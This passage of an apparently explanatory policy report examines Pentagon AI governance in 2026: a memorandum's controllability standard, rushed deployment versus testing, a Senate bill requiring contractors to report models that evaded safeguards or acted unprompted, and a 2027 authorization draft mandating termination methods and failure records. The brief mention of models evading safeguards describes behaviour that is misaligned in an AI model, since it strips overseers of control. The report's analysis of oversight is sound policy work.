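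The memorandum's definition of "controllability" is more promising, because it requires that people be able to monitor a system's operation and "take corrective action as needed". Somebody in the government must therefore be able to halt a model. This is presumably the commander using it, since the memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable and mentions nobody else. Small Wars Journal similarly points out that the ban on unlawful surveillance has no dedicated oversight body or reporting requirement.

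### Speed and evaluation

Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers to speed were overdue for removal, but they complain that the Department removed them without building the capacity to test what came through. In their account, the memorandum repeated the mistake by calling for assurance without naming an office or directing any money to it. They also write that the memorandum required agencies to deploy new models within a month, but that deadline is in the January strategy. The memorandum's wording is the vaguer "without delay", which puts much the same pressure on testers.

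They add that too little testing can defeat the purpose of moving fast, because soldiers who do not know how a model fails may learn to distrust it and work around it. The Department set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it missed the deadline and did not report the projects' status. Nobody outside the Department knows why, but the delay followed six months of removing requirements, which suggests that paperwork was not the only cause.

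The administration bases its case on the harm caused by delay. The memorandum blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" that kept advanced tools from troops and left them dependent on single vendors, while rivals developed military AI with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that demand for AI within the agencies is surging. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy may be out of date within six months, and that the country has to respond to whatever its adversaries bring to the battlefield.

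The case for faster approval has merit. If developers release a new model every 90 days and approval takes 90 days, the military will always receive a model on the day a better one comes out. An adversary who can download an open model on its release does not have to wait. Older models have faults too, and the troops who must keep using them bear the consequences.

But this is a reason to field a model that is better at the job in question, and someone has to find out whether it is. A model that is better overall can still be worse at a particular task, such as judging how old an image is. Small Wars Journal observes that the memorandum treats speed and safety as parallel processes, whereas earlier policy made safety a condition for fielding. The Department could field a model on day 30 and keep testing it until day 90, which would give testers the time they need and troops the model they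 want. But this would be safe only if a bad result on day 60 took the model out of service, and no office outside the chain of command has clear authority to remove it.

### What Congress has done and might do

Congress has so far mostly asked for plans and information. Besides requiring that waivers be reported, its 2026 authorization act created an AI Futures Steering Committee. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the committee will write policy on evaluating and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist now. That work would not by itself stop a current model. The Institute for Law & AI also lists a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models among the act's main provisions.

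#### The October bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the Department (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These companies would have to disclose how they secure their models, who has access to the weights, and any past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to certify every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report thefts and similar incidents within 72 hours of discovery, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of judging them serious.

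The bill would give the Department much of what a safety office would want to know from developers, but nothing in the reported provisions gives anyone the power to halt a model. Under it, the Department could have learned about the 2026 break-ins from a legally required report instead of a company's publication. Developers would still not hear about failures on classified networks, and the seven-day rule would not specify whom they should ask for an emergency shutdown.

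#### The 2027 defense authorization bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the 2027 defense authorization act, finished in June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law, along with testing standards. Covered systems would need human supervision, "methods for intervention or termination", a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The testing director would have to ensure that the systems work as expected. A central repository would hold records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

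The draft would also bar the military from letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and from using AI to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. NOTUS describes that ban more narrowly, as covering constitutionally protected groups and individuals, and the Arms Control Association finds it less specific than rival Democratic proposals. Even so, a Republican-led committee had accepted limits on both issues over which the Department had blacklisted Anthropic four months earlier.

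Much of the language on testing and human judgment comes from Directive 3000.09, but the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive it. If the final law also left out the deputy secretary's waiver, the three reviewers could veto new autonomous weapons, and only Congress could take that power away. The incident repository would also help with the old images, because a pattern that looks like bad luck in one command is easier to recognise when reports from ten commands are collected in one place.

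None of this gives anyone the power to keep a model halted against a commander's wishes. The requirement for "methods for intervention or termination" ensures that a switch exists, but operators and their superiors control it. The testing director would have a statutory duty to ensure that systems work, but the published descriptions include no right to withdraw one that doesn't. The director's office would also have half its former staff. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal called the codification a step forward, but said that without ways to hold people to account, it might preserve only "the appearance of human control."

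The draft is not yet law. Senate leaders withdrew a motion to take it up on July 23, according to BillTrack50 (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by mid-October the full House had passed its own version but the Senate had not. In November, Senate appropriators were still citing the committee's bill. The two chambers would also have to reconcile their texts, and a draft from the House Armed Services Committee has a section titled "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework". Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

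#### A command with its own testers

The Senate draft would also create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. A committee staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that it would have "some test and evaluation authorities, and limited acquisition authorities". Hegseth separately proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

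A command that tests the systems it uses would find faults sooner than a distant office, and it could switch off a bad system without asking anyone. It would also decide whether its own weapons were good enough. The Department would then be expanding testing inside an operational command while cutting the one testing office that reports to Congress, roughly as people who hold the fourth view would have predicted.
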